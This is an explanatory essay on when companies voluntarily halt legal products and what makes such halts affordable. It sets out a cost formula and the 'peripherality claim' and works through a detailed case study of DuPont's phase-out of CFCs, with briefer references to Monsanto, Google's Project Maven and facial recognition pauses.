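# When companies voluntarily halted a product or technology, and what made it affordable

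## What a voluntary halt is and what it means to afford one

Companies sometimes stop making, selling or developing a product while the law still allows it. Chemical, seed and software companies have all done so, usually under pressure. What made it affordable to give up a legal business, and do companies halt products only when little revenue is at stake? The answers matter for AI developers, because several earn nearly all their revenue from one kind of product and have no other business to support them if they halt it.

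Four cases come up most often. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would phase out all its production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerant and propellant gases that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. It was then the dominant producer (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, committed the company not to commercialize technologies that make a crop's seed sterile, so that farmers cannot replant it (*Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President*, 1999). In June 2018 Google's head of cloud computing, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage (Fortune, *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and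 Microsoft each announced limits on their facial recognition business within a few days of one another (Michigan Public, *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology*, 2020).

### What counts as a voluntary halt

A voluntary halt is a company's decision to stop, or not to start, a product, sale or line of development that the law still allows. The halted line is the product, service, contract or research programme that the company gives up.

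This leaves out companies that stop because a legal ban has taken effect. President George H. W. Bush set the end of 1995 as the deadline for ending American CFC production, so a firm that shut its plant on that date was obeying the law. DuPont's announcement, more than seven years earlier, was a voluntary halt.

Regulators call some recalls voluntary even though the company was not free to go on selling the goods as they were. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a recall, in its *Investigations Operations Manual* (2025), as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the agency considers to be in violation of the law. The FDA calls the recall voluntary if the firm starts it. If the firm does nothing, the agency may request a recall, usually for the most dangerous products, and it can order one for some goods, such as adulterated food, medical devices and tobacco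 products. A recall may also be only a repair or a new label, after which sales continue. The FDA has a separate term, market withdrawal, for removing goods that involve a minor violation or none, but its examples are routine matters such as stock rotation.

Companies also close product lines simply because they lose money, which isn't restraint. A useful test is whether the company would have kept selling the product if the objection to it had disappeared, which a firm closing a failed product would not have done. DuPont probably would have kept selling CFCs, since the industry's output was growing again in the mid-1980s and DuPont's scientists saw no end to the growth. But Maxwell and Briscoe describe the business as only marginally profitable, so DuPont's exit was closer to an ordinary business closure than the word "halt" suggests. Outsiders rarely see the internal accounts that would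 settle such a case.

### Degrees of voluntariness

Few companies halt a product without some pressure to do so. A company may expect a new law, fear lawsuits, face a boycott or be losing staff. These pressures leave it legally free to continue but change what it gains by stopping. Halts are therefore voluntary to different degrees, from the company that gives up a safe and profitable line on principle to the one that stops a few months before a ban. At least two of the four cases involved a regulatory threat, meaning the chance, as seen at the time, that law would soon end or restrict the line anyway. An environmental manager in DuPont's CFC division thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted, and a bill to limit federal police use of facial recognition was before Congress when Amazon announced its pause.

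Much of the vocabulary for studying these pressures comes from the economist David Baron. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) separates three motives for a company that gives something up for others' benefit: it expects to profit, it is altruistic, or an activist has threatened it. An outsider can't tell from the press release which motive applies. Baron calls the contest between activist and company private politics. A later article, *Going Head to Head* (2003), describes it as a campaign that presses a company directly to change its behavior, without relying on new laws or the enforcement of existing ones. The activist's power comes from the possibility that the public will take its side.

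His best example is Shell. In 1995 Shell UK planned to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage facility weighing about 14,500 tons, in the North Sea. Greenpeace activists occupied it in April with journalists alongside, and by June German drivers were boycotting Shell's petrol stations. Sales there fell by 20 to 30 percent, and by as much as 40 percent in some areas. Shell gave up the plan the same month. Shell halted a method of disposal rather than a product, but the same financial comparison applies to products. Shell was risking a petrol business worth far more than whatever it hoped to save by sinking the structure.

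Baron argues that boycotts threaten firms that sell to ordinary consumers who can easily switch brands, as petrol buyers can, but that a maker of machine tools has less to fear. By that reasoning, a consumer boycott would have been an ineffective way to oppose Project Maven, because the customer was the Defense Department. The pressure on Google came from its own employees. More than 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, and Fortune reported that at least a dozen resigned.

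Pressure can also fail. When Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a boycott in 1982 to win more business for Black-owned firms, the company pointed to its record of minority hiring, sent an executive to answer Jackson city by city, and outlasted the campaign. Baron suspects that most boycotts fail and that people remember the ones that worked. But he adds that counting boycotts would understate the activists' influence, since many firms change their policies early to avoid becoming a target. A collection of famous halts therefore overrepresents successful campaigns and may miss companies that quietly dropped a project before anyone complained.

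Companies can act early to forestall legislators as well as activists. In what economists call pre-emptive self-regulation, a company restrains itself a little so that the state will not restrain it more. Egorov and Harstad (2017) model both situations in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*. Without an active regulator, firms in their model restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and private politics helps the activists and hurts the firms. With an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to head off public regulation, and private politics instead helps the firms and hurts the activists. A plausible reading is that a partial concession lets the firm keep more than a regulator would have left it. They also find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but brings delay.

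In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. The experiments dealt only with environmental policy, and real legislatures have other concerns, but the result is some reason for suspicion when a whole industry announces a limited halt in the same week.

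In 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition software and said it hoped this would give Congress time to pass appropriate rules. The campaign group Fight for the Future replied that Amazon wanted its own lawyers to help write them. Both could be true, since a company can sincerely want a law and also want it to be mild. A company can even want a strict law. DuPont came to support international limits on CFCs partly because customers would not pay more for its replacements while CFCs remained on sale. A company that halts a product while a law is pending may therefore be trying to prevent the law, shape it or speed it up. To tell which, one has to look at what the company asked legislators for.

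### Four forms of halt

What a company gives up depends a good deal on the form of the halt.

Ending an existing product is the most familiar form of voluntary halt, as when DuPont stopped making CFCs. Another example is IBM, whose chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in June 2020 that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software, as quoted in Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Because an existing product has customers, staff and equipment, ending it brings immediate costs, which managers can estimate from the product's accounts.

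A company that declines to launch a product may have nothing to close down. Shapiro wrote that Monsanto did not yet own any sterile-seed technology, and that the version it expected to acquire through a merger was at least five years from any possible sale and might never work commercially. The loss in such a case can only be forecast, and could range from nothing to the company's next large business.

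Letting a contract lapse falls in between. Google served out its 18 months on Maven, so it broke no promise to the Pentagon and kept being paid until March 2019. It gave up the renewal and any work that might have followed.

A company can also keep the product but refuse to sell it to one class of customer. Amazon barred the police from using its facial recognition software, Rekognition, but kept supplying other users, including organizations that search for missing children and trafficking victims. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that his company had not been selling facial recognition to law enforcement and would not begin until there was a national law. Microsoft was both refusing a customer and deciding not to start, and cases will often fit more than one category.

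Halts of the same form can differ widely in scope, meaning the products, customers, countries and period they cover. DuPont's 1988 decision covered all its CFCs but gave no timetable, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* noted that April. By contrast, 15 makers of foam food containers were about to sign pledges to stop using CFCs by the end of the year. Monsanto ruled out sterile seed but expressly kept open the option of switching off a crop's engineered trait by other means. A narrow or temporary halt is cheaper because the company keeps the rest of its business and can later resume what it stopped.

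A company that resumes a halted product may not come back to the same market. If rivals carry on, the halted business can move to them, which is known as displacement. Baron includes this shift in competitive position in what a company must weigh when an activist targets it or its rival. Displacement can make a halt costlier for the company and less useful to the world.

### The cost of a halt

All of this fits into a short sum. Let C be the cost of the halt to the company, compared with carrying on:

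C = (1 − p)V + A − B − D − R

The terms, all except p in money, are these:

- V is the value today of the line's future profits, on the assumption that it stays legal.
- p is the chance that the company would lose those profits anyway, usually because of a new law. Only the remainder, (1 − p)V, is really the company's to give up.
- A is the added cost of leaving: equipment scrapped early, penalties on contracts, severance pay. Costs that a later ban would have imposed in any event do not belong here.
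- B is the profit from a substitute, a product the same company can sell to the customers of the halted line. It counts only so far as the halt brings it about.
- D is the liability that the company avoids, such as damages on goods it would otherwise have sold. Stopping does nothing about claims for past sales.
- R is the gain in goodwill and staff retention. It includes customers who would have joined a boycott, employees who would have resigned, and legislators who might have gone after the company's other products.

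Two invented examples, with figures in millions of dollars, show how the terms work together. In the first, a ban is likely and the company has a substitute ready. In the second, the company faces no liability and no prospect of a ban, and it has nothing else to sell the same customers.

| | Ban likely, substitute ready | No ban in prospect, no substitute |
|---|---|---|
| V, future profits if legal | 100 | 100 |
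| p, chance of losing them anyway | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1 − p)V | 40 | 100 |
| A, added exit costs | 10 | 10 |
| B, substitute profits | 30 | 0 |
| D, liability avoided | 10 | 0 |
| R, goodwill and staff | 5 | 5 |
| **C, cost of the halt** | **5** | **105** |

The line is the same and would earn the same profits in both columns, yet halting it costs 21 times as much in one as in the other. The threat of law accounts for 60 of the difference, the substitute for 30 and the avoided liability for 10. Small changes in expectation matter too. Setting C to zero and solving for p gives a break-even point:

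p = 1 − (B + D + R − A)/V

In the left-hand column, this comes to 0.65. If managers in that case raise their estimate of the chance of a ban from 60 to 65 percent, the halt no longer has an expected cost, and above 65 percent the company can expect to gain from it.

Whether a company can afford C depends on C divided by F, the company's total value. A cost of 105 is 5.25 percent of the value of a company worth 2,000. Shareholders would notice the loss, but the company would survive. The same cost is 87.5 percent of the value of a company worth 120 that has almost nothing apart from the halted product line. If a ban is likely and a substitute is ready, C falls to 0.25 percent of the larger company's value and about 4 percent of the smaller one's. If investors expecting the ban had already marked the smaller company down to 60, its figure would be nearer 8 percent. A company with a single product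 can therefore afford a halt if a ban is likely or it has something else to sell.

The sum also helps distinguish Baron's three motives. If C is negative without any activist pressure, stopping is ordinary good business. If C is negative only because a boycott or staff revolt has raised R, the company is yielding to a threat. If C is positive and the managers know it, they are giving up money for something they value, and altruism in Baron's sense is the natural description. Managers may misjudge the numbers, so a halt they expected to pay for itself may lose money.

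R is the term most open to abuse, because nobody outside the company can observe it directly. Anyone who believes that companies never make sacrifices can explain away any costly halt by supposing that the goodwill was worth it. An analyst can guard against this by relying on what people at the company knew and wrote when they decided, and on measured effects such as Shell's lost petrol sales. Goodwill can also lead to later demands on a company. BP built a reputation in the late 1990s as the oil company that took climate change seriously, and campaigners then held it to that standard over drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. By Baron's account, a Greenpeace campaigner said that BP's green branding had given the group its impetus. In November 2002, BP left the lobbying group that was campaigning to open the refuge.

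### Why revenue share can mislead

Revenue is not part of the calculation of whether a company could afford a halt, and relying on it can lead to the wrong conclusion. Most discussions still consider only the product line's share of revenue, understandably, since companies publish revenue and nobody publishes p or B.

Suppose a company is worth 2,000 and has yearly revenue of 1,000. One of its lines brings in 300 a year but makes a profit of only 3, so at ten times yearly profit it is worth 30. Another line brings in 10 a year and makes no profit yet, but it has a one in five chance of growing into a business worth 1,000, which gives it an expected value of 200. Leaving the other terms aside, giving up the second line would cost 10 percent of the company's value, compared with 1.5 percent for the first, even though the first brings in 30 times as much revenue.

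A growth option is the value of future business that a line may open up, beyond what it earns now. Maven is the obvious example among the four cases. Greene's division took the contract as part of a push to sell cloud services to the government, a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated. It was also pursuing JEDI, a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract. Comparing Maven's fees with Google's total revenue leaves out the value of this potential business. Google may not have given up the whole option by letting Maven lapse, though, since it remained free to bid for other work.

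A halted product's revenue can also overstate what the company loses by halting it, if the company sells a substitute. DuPont planned to sell replacements for its main CFCs at five to ten times the price of the old gases, so its loss would have been far smaller than its CFC revenue.

### The peripherality claim in two forms

A sceptic about corporate restraint will say that companies give up only what they can spare. A testable version of this view, the peripherality claim, is that companies voluntarily halt a business line only when it is peripheral, meaning that it supplies a small share of the company's present revenue and profit and of its expected growth. The definition includes expected growth so that a promising young business doesn't count as peripheral merely because it has few sales so far.

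If "only when" is taken strictly, one clear case of a company voluntarily halting a central product line would refute the claim. The many small, objectionable products still on sale are not evidence against it, because it does not imply that companies halt every peripheral line. What counts as a small share has to be set before looking at the cases. Otherwise, a defender of the claim can always raise the threshold to explain away a counterexample.

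A defender can also shift the claim more subtly. If a company gave up a large business, the defender may answer that a ban was coming anyway, or that the company had a replacement. Both points may be true, but the defender has then conceded that the line was central and is making a different claim, that companies halt a line only when C is small beside F. C can be low because a line is small, but also because a ban is likely or a good substitute exists, and these can apply to large lines too. The difference matters in practice because outsiders can do little about how central a product is to a company, while legislators can raise p and customers can raise R.

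The weak form is that companies halt a line more often when it is peripheral. A single exception does not refute it, but a list of famous halts is not enough to support it. Suppose that eight of ten known halts involved peripheral lines, and that campaigners had objected to 80 peripheral lines and 20 central ones. Companies then halted one in ten of each, so centrality made no difference. To support the weak form, one must also count the contested lines that companies kept, and allow for the fact that activists choose their targets partly by how likely they are to win.

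If the strict form is true, a single-line company, one that earns nearly all its revenue from one kind of product, will never voluntarily stop its main business, whatever it has promised. If only the weak form is true, a halt is unlikely but possible, and a credible threat of law or a substitute the company could sell could make it more likely. Under either form, the company might still refuse a class of customer, let a contract run out or hold back one unreleased product, because each of these can be peripheral to its business even though the product line as a whole is not.

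## DuPont's exit from CFCs and the role of a replacement product

CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so its decision to stop making them doesn't contradict the peripherality claim. The case is more useful for studying the role of substitutes. DuPont defended CFCs for more than a decade while it had no profitable replacement, and gave them up when it expected to have one. How much of that change was due to the new chemicals, and how much to the law that would make customers buy them?

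CFCs are cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and cars, propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean electronic circuits. They are also very stable. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, around a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide and ordinary oxygen. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms bond and free the chlorine to react again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the Earth's surface,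 where it causes skin cancer and damages crops and marine life.

### A promise with a condition

DuPont responded to the 1974 hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone with a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975. It said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. The quotation comes from a hostile Greenpeace account, *Du Pont: A Case Study in the 3D Corporate Strategy*, but Maxwell and Briscoe quote a very similar pledge from the same year. DuPont's pledge included no outside judge of whether the evidence was good enough. Meanwhile, the company asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for industry-funded research. A spokesman warned that CFC-related businesses contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

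Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would drop CFC propellants, and other consumer goods companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In March 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two other agencies banned the propellants in spray cans, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). European governments rejected the American approach, so producers such as ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that DuPont and the other US producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the American restrictions. The lost sales also left them with too many plants, and for more than a decade CFC prices rose no faster than inflation.

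DuPont therefore knew about displacement from experience. It had also spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). By the end of the decade, its scientists had identified several candidates, but all were too toxic or too costly.

In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted a 16 percent loss of ozone, the EPA proposed to extend its controls beyond aerosols and eventually ban CFCs. DuPont helped organize a trade group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the plan. The threat of regulation soon faded, as new Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the predicted loss to between 2 and 4 percent and the Reagan administration did not want more rules. DuPont stopped funding its substitutes programme. Richard Heckert, who was DuPont's chairman by 1988, later wrote that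 the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive."

Heckert's explanation is self-serving, but its economic reasoning is right. If DuPont had stopped making CFCs in 1980, its customers would have bought them from Allied-Signal or ICI. The substitute's profit, B in the cost formula, would then have been close to zero, however good the substitute was chemically.

### From resistance to a treaty

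In 1985 British scientists discovered that ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring on a scale nobody had predicted. Researchers argued over whether chlorine or natural air movements caused the loss, but the word "hole" affected the public in a way that forecasts of gradual thinning never had.

In June 1986 two DuPont employees, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the science again using new production figures. Steed was an environmental manager in the division that made Freon, DuPont's brand of CFCs, and McFarland was an atmospheric scientist. DuPont had relied on the drop in world output after the aerosol restrictions to argue for delay, but refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had since made up the difference. Steed and McFarland found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. They recommended holding production at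 its existing level, and senior management agreed.

Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, set out the new policy that September in DuPont's position statement. He wrote that CFCs posed no immediate hazard at current emission levels, but that scientists could not yet specify a safe rate of growth, so it would be prudent to limit emissions worldwide through a United Nations protocol. He acknowledged that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone enough reason to sell substitutes. He thought that with the right incentives, companies could introduce them in volume in roughly five years.

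DuPont also revived its research into CFC substitutes in 1986. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted a law that would help it exploit the breakthrough. These producers reluctantly accepted the case for limits, but only at levels that left room for growth.

DuPont feared a strict American law that left foreign competitors alone. In 1986 EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) helps explain why the threat of such a law was believable. The US government estimated that the benefits of controls to Americans, mainly in better health, exceeded the costs by so much that the country would have gained by acting alone. DuPont therefore could not count on the usual argument that unilateral action was pointless.

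The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to cut production and imports of the main CFCs to half their 1986 levels by 1998. The EPA and environmental groups had wanted a complete phase-out within about ten years, while DuPont's officials preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. DuPont backed the compromise. Maxwell and Briscoe report that its support depended partly on American negotiators making sure the treaty gave European producers no competitive advantage.

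The treaty helped DuPont by restraining rivals who might otherwise have taken its customers and by signaling to those customers that CFCs would become scarce. A refrigerator maker planning new models would not want to depend on a gas that might run short. For that reason, Maxwell and Briscoe argue, DuPont and other producers understood that even a freeze on production would eventually lead to a full phase-out.

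### Twenty days in March 1988

On 16 September 1987, the day the Protocol was signed, a research aircraft flew from southern Chile into the ozone hole. As it entered, chlorine monoxide rose to about 500 times its normal level and ozone fell sharply, according to readings published by the trade magazine C&EN (1988). Molina and Rowland's mechanism had predicted the presence of chlorine monoxide.

*Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology, records that three US senators asked DuPont in February 1988 to stop making CFCs. Heckert refused on 4 March. In a letter quoted by Greenpeace, he affirmed the 1975 promise but wrote that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions." He added that no one could measure how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone.

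The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously on 14 March. The next day the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists under NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by as much as 6 percent in winter. Earlier models had predicted such losses only well in the future. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the findings were public, he and Steed recommended that DuPont cut production. On 24 March, 20 days after Heckert's refusal, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

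DuPont promised to stop making CFCs as substitutes became available but set no timetable, though a business school case, INSEAD's *Industry CFC Replacement Strategies* (1993), gives the target as the end of the 1990s. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that month that company officials thought alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away. Their best hope for replacing CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most widely used types, was a chlorine-free compound, HFC-134a. Steed told the newspaper that there were no guarantees. Another promising chemical, a solvent for electronics, had recently proved so poisonous to laboratory animals that the biologists advised the company not to count on it before the two-year test was over. If HFC-134a had failed in the same way, DuPont could have kept making CFCs for years without breaking its promise.

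The end date moved several times after that. In January 1990 DuPont testified that bringing the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption," according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry predictions of this kind. In October 1991 DuPont adopted 1996 as its own date in response to a United Nations assessment that ozone was thinning faster than expected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). President Bush then set a legal deadline of the end of 1995, with exceptions for essential uses and for servicing some existing equipment, as the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1992) record.

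In March 1993 DuPont went further and said it would stop making CFCs at the end of 1994, a year before it had to. The Clinton administration asked it to continue, presumably to spare owners of older cooling equipment a shortage. Supermarket News reported that DuPont agreed to continue until the end of 1995 and received the option of making up to 84 million pounds of CFCs that year, though it intended only to fill orders. A DuPont spokeswoman said the company had invested over $500 million in alternatives and had expected customers to have switched by then.

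DuPont thus ended up with the same date as the American ban. In a 1992 advertisement that Greenpeace quotes, the company promised to end CFC sales only in the "US and other developed countries." The Protocol allowed developing countries to use CFCs until 2010.

Even so, the 1988 announcement influenced the law. Falkner calls it the key event in turning the treaty from a limit on CFCs into a plan for their elimination. Once the largest producer had endorsed a full phase-out, governments could hardly keep regarding one as impractical. That September the EPA's administrator, Lee Thomas, said for the first time that countries had to go beyond the Protocol's requirements, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. In June 1990 governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Thomas had cited the Trends Panel, however, and Parson's chapter *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*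 (2003) traces the spreading calls for elimination to the new science. DuPont's decision and the panel's findings came so close together that nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed.

### What the exit cost

DuPont's CFC sales are usually put at about $600 million a year, or about 2 percent of company revenue. The sales figure is roughly consistent with other available estimates. The Los Angeles Times valued the whole CFC market at $2.7 billion a year in 1988, and DuPont had held nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s. A quarter of that market would be $675 million.

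Profits are harder to determine. CFC-11 and CFC-12 earned little, partly because DuPont had to offer large customers substantial discounts. CFC-113, the solvent used in electronics, was more profitable. The table below shows what can be documented for each term of the cost formula and what an outsider has to guess.

| Term | Documented | Guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| V, future CFC profits if legal | Sales of about $600 million a year, with thin margins on the main products | The exact margin and future growth |
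| p, chance of losing them anyway | A treaty requiring a 50 percent cut by 1998 | The chance of a full ban, as managers saw it in March 1988 |
| A, added exit costs | A phase-out lasting more than seven years | The cost of closing any plants early, probably small |
| B, substitute profits | Expected prices 5 to 10 times those of CFC-11 and CFC-12; over $500 million invested by 1993 | Sales, margins, and how much the announcement itself added |
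| D, liability avoided | No figure | Whether a court would ever have blamed one producer for ozone loss |
| R, goodwill and staff | Praise from officials and environmentalists; an EPA award in 1990 | Its value in money |

As a rough estimate, suppose DuPont earned 5 percent on its CFC sales, or $30 million a year. At ten times yearly profit, the business was worth $300 million. If DuPont expected to keep selling until 2000, twelve years later, then at a discount rate of 10 percent the profits after that date made up only about 32 percent of that value, or $96 million. If managers also saw a 70 percent chance that the law would end the business by then anyway, the expected value of the profits they were giving up was about $29 million.

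The 5 percent margin and the 70 percent chance of a ban are both guesses. A 10 percent margin and a 40 percent chance would raise the figure to about $115 million, while a 2 percent margin and a 90 percent chance would reduce it to about $4 million. The estimate also ignores sales lost as production wound down, although the Protocol would have eliminated many of those anyway. Anywhere in this range, DuPont gave up much less in CFC profits than the $500 million it put into alternatives. It took the larger financial risk on the replacements, which might have failed their safety tests or lost the market to a rival's product.

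The case fits the formula awkwardly because DuPont could change p, the chance of losing the profits anyway, which the formula treats as outside a company's control. DuPont was the biggest producer, so by endorsing limits in 1986 and a phase-out in 1988 it made a ban more likely, which a small producer could not have done. This reduced the value of its CFC business and increased the value of its substitutes.

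It is easy to exaggerate how much DuPont's announcement added to the market for substitutes, because the Montreal Protocol had already opened a large part of it. The announcement mostly sped up the shift, by giving customers a reason to switch sooner and encouraging governments to tighten the treaty.

The substitutes also sold less widely than DuPont had planned. Electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or change the process so the boards needed no cleaning. Falkner reports that world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and that DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business without replacement sales. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the chemical industry's alternatives.

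Congress reduced the gains further. When a law restricts the supply of a product that customers still need, the price tends to rise, and producers can profit from the shortage. In 1990 Congress imposed a windfall profits tax to capture some of that profit. It also limited HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs.

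Falkner nonetheless judges that the industry's strategy of relying on HFCs, which contain no chlorine, eventually succeeded. Large commercial refrigeration, the biggest part of the cooling market, kept using the chemical companies' products.

### New science or a new market?

DuPont said it based the 1988 decision on science. Dwight Bedsole, one of its managers, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Heckert said the company had not hesitated once hard evidence appeared.

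Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont was pursuing its economic interests, and that regulation let it exchange a mature, barely profitable business for a better one. Statements by some of the company's own people support this view. Glas observed that $3 billion of CFCs were sold worldwide each year, that regulation was about to eliminate 70 percent of the business, and that this created "a tremendous market potential." Years later Michael Parr, a DuPont advocacy manager, said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that in his industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle." Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), thought expiring patents on CFCs gave chemical companies a further reason to want new products. DuPont officials denied that patents had any influence.

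Either scientific evidence or commercial interest could explain much of the chronology. When DuPont cut its research in the early 1980s, the predicted ozone loss had shrunk, but so had the threat of regulation. When it brought its CFC phase-out deadline forward in 1991, the scientific findings on ozone loss had worsened and its substitutes were nearly ready.

DuPont's 1986 reversal on regulation is harder to explain by new evidence of harm. The cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still in dispute, and Glas was still writing that there was no immediate hazard. Steed and McFarland's modelling was genuine scientific work, and a cap on production was a reasonable response to it. But similar models had predicted serious ozone losses in 1980, when DuPont fought the EPA. By 1986 the company also faced a likely domestic law and poor margins on CFCs.

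A purely commercial explanation does not easily account for DuPont's reversal in March 1988. Neither the price of CFCs nor the progress of HFC-134a is known to have changed between 4 and 24 March. If DuPont had already wanted a total phase-out for business reasons, Heckert could have agreed to the senators' request and taken the credit. Instead he refused in writing and had to reverse himself within three weeks, and the obvious cause is the Trends Panel.

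The panel's findings could have influenced DuPont as evidence that CFCs were doing harm, but also because they made stricter law more likely. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont's officials recognized this at the time. Malloy, the company's vice-president for external affairs, was also warning colleagues that another producer would announce a withdrawal first if DuPont delayed. Falkner adds that the panel had not conclusively proved that CFCs caused the losses and had not called for any particular policy. DuPont could have insisted that the Protocol was precaution enough, as most CFC users did. A firmer assessment came only later, in July 1989, when UNEP (1989) wrote that the weight of evidence strongly indicated that chlorinated and brominated chemicals were mainly responsible for the Antarctic losses.

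The panel's findings probably explain why DuPont acted in March 1988 rather than a year or two later. But DuPont was able to reverse a policy it had held for 13 years in just nine days because it had decided in 1986 that its future lay with substitutes, and the treaty had since created a market for them. If the same findings had arrived in 1980, with no treaty and no affordable substitute, DuPont would more likely have disputed them.

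DuPont's behavior afterwards suggests that it wanted a phase-out at a pace that suited its production. In January 1990, it had no large supply of HFC-134a to sell, though it planned to begin commercial production by the end of that year. It told Congress that month that a 1996 deadline would be disruptive. In 1991 its executives were urging the EPA to speed up the phase-out. New measurements had strengthened the case for moving faster, so this does not prove a commercial motive, but DuPont never pressed for a deadline it was not ready to meet.

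A case summary from INSEAD (2026) describes nearly two decades of "tergiversation" before the 1988 decision and raises the question of why DuPont did not act in the early 1970s. For much of that time, the company had no good business reason to stop, and it could interpret its standing promise for itself. The formula leaves out the harm caused by delay because that harm fell on other people. The journalist Eugene Linden noted that billions of pounds of CFCs already produced would keep seeping into the atmosphere however quickly manufacturers stopped.

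### How other producers responded

DuPont's competitors were less impressed than the public. Mike Harris of ICI said in 1988 that everyone had known for some time that CFCs of this kind would eventually disappear. Atochem opposed the Montreal Protocol until the end of the negotiations but came to accept it after the signing.

Thirteen of the large producers then jointly tested possible substitutes for toxicity and environmental effects, which spared each company the expense of repeating the work, but they still competed to start production first. DuPont spent more than $30 million on finding alternatives in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, the largest effort in the industry, and expected to have HFC-134a on sale several months before ICI. ICI committed more firmly to HFCs, while DuPont and Atochem also expanded their production of HCFCs. Government positions followed these investments to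 some extent. In the early 1990s most European countries pressed for an early end to certain HCFCs, while the United States, whose largest producer had invested in them, was more cautious.

Hoechst, the largest German producer, accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988. In April 1989 it set a target of 1995, which Solvay, the only other producer in Germany, also adopted. Hoechst later moved its date to 1994 and became the first chemical company to stop making CFCs. According to Falkner, CFCs supplied only 0.5 percent of its turnover of around 40 billion marks, and the company was already moving from cheap bulk chemicals to more profitable specialties. Its managers saw little reason to put up with bad publicity for so small a business. CFCs were about a quarter as important to Hoechst as to DuPont, and Hoechst left the market sooner, which is consistent with the weak form of the peripherality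 claim. But a German parliamentary commission had called for a 95 percent reduction and Greenpeace was campaigning against the company, so its small stake was not the only reason.

In 1988, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* quoted an industry figure who expected other companies to fill the gap if DuPont and others withdrew. The Montreal Protocol largely prevented this, a protection that a company acting without a treaty would not have had. By the time of Sunstein's article, some 183 countries had ratified the treaty, and global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent. Production did grow for a time in developing countries, which had longer deadlines.

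### The climate problem with the replacements

HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they trap heat. HFC-134a warms the climate far more than the same amount of carbon dioxide, although industry released much less of it. The danger was foreseeable, since the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had warned in 1975 that CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*), and Glas discussed their greenhouse effect in his 1986 statement. Chemical companies and governments wanted replacements quickly, and Falkner finds that they largely ignored warnings that the new compounds might also need regulating.

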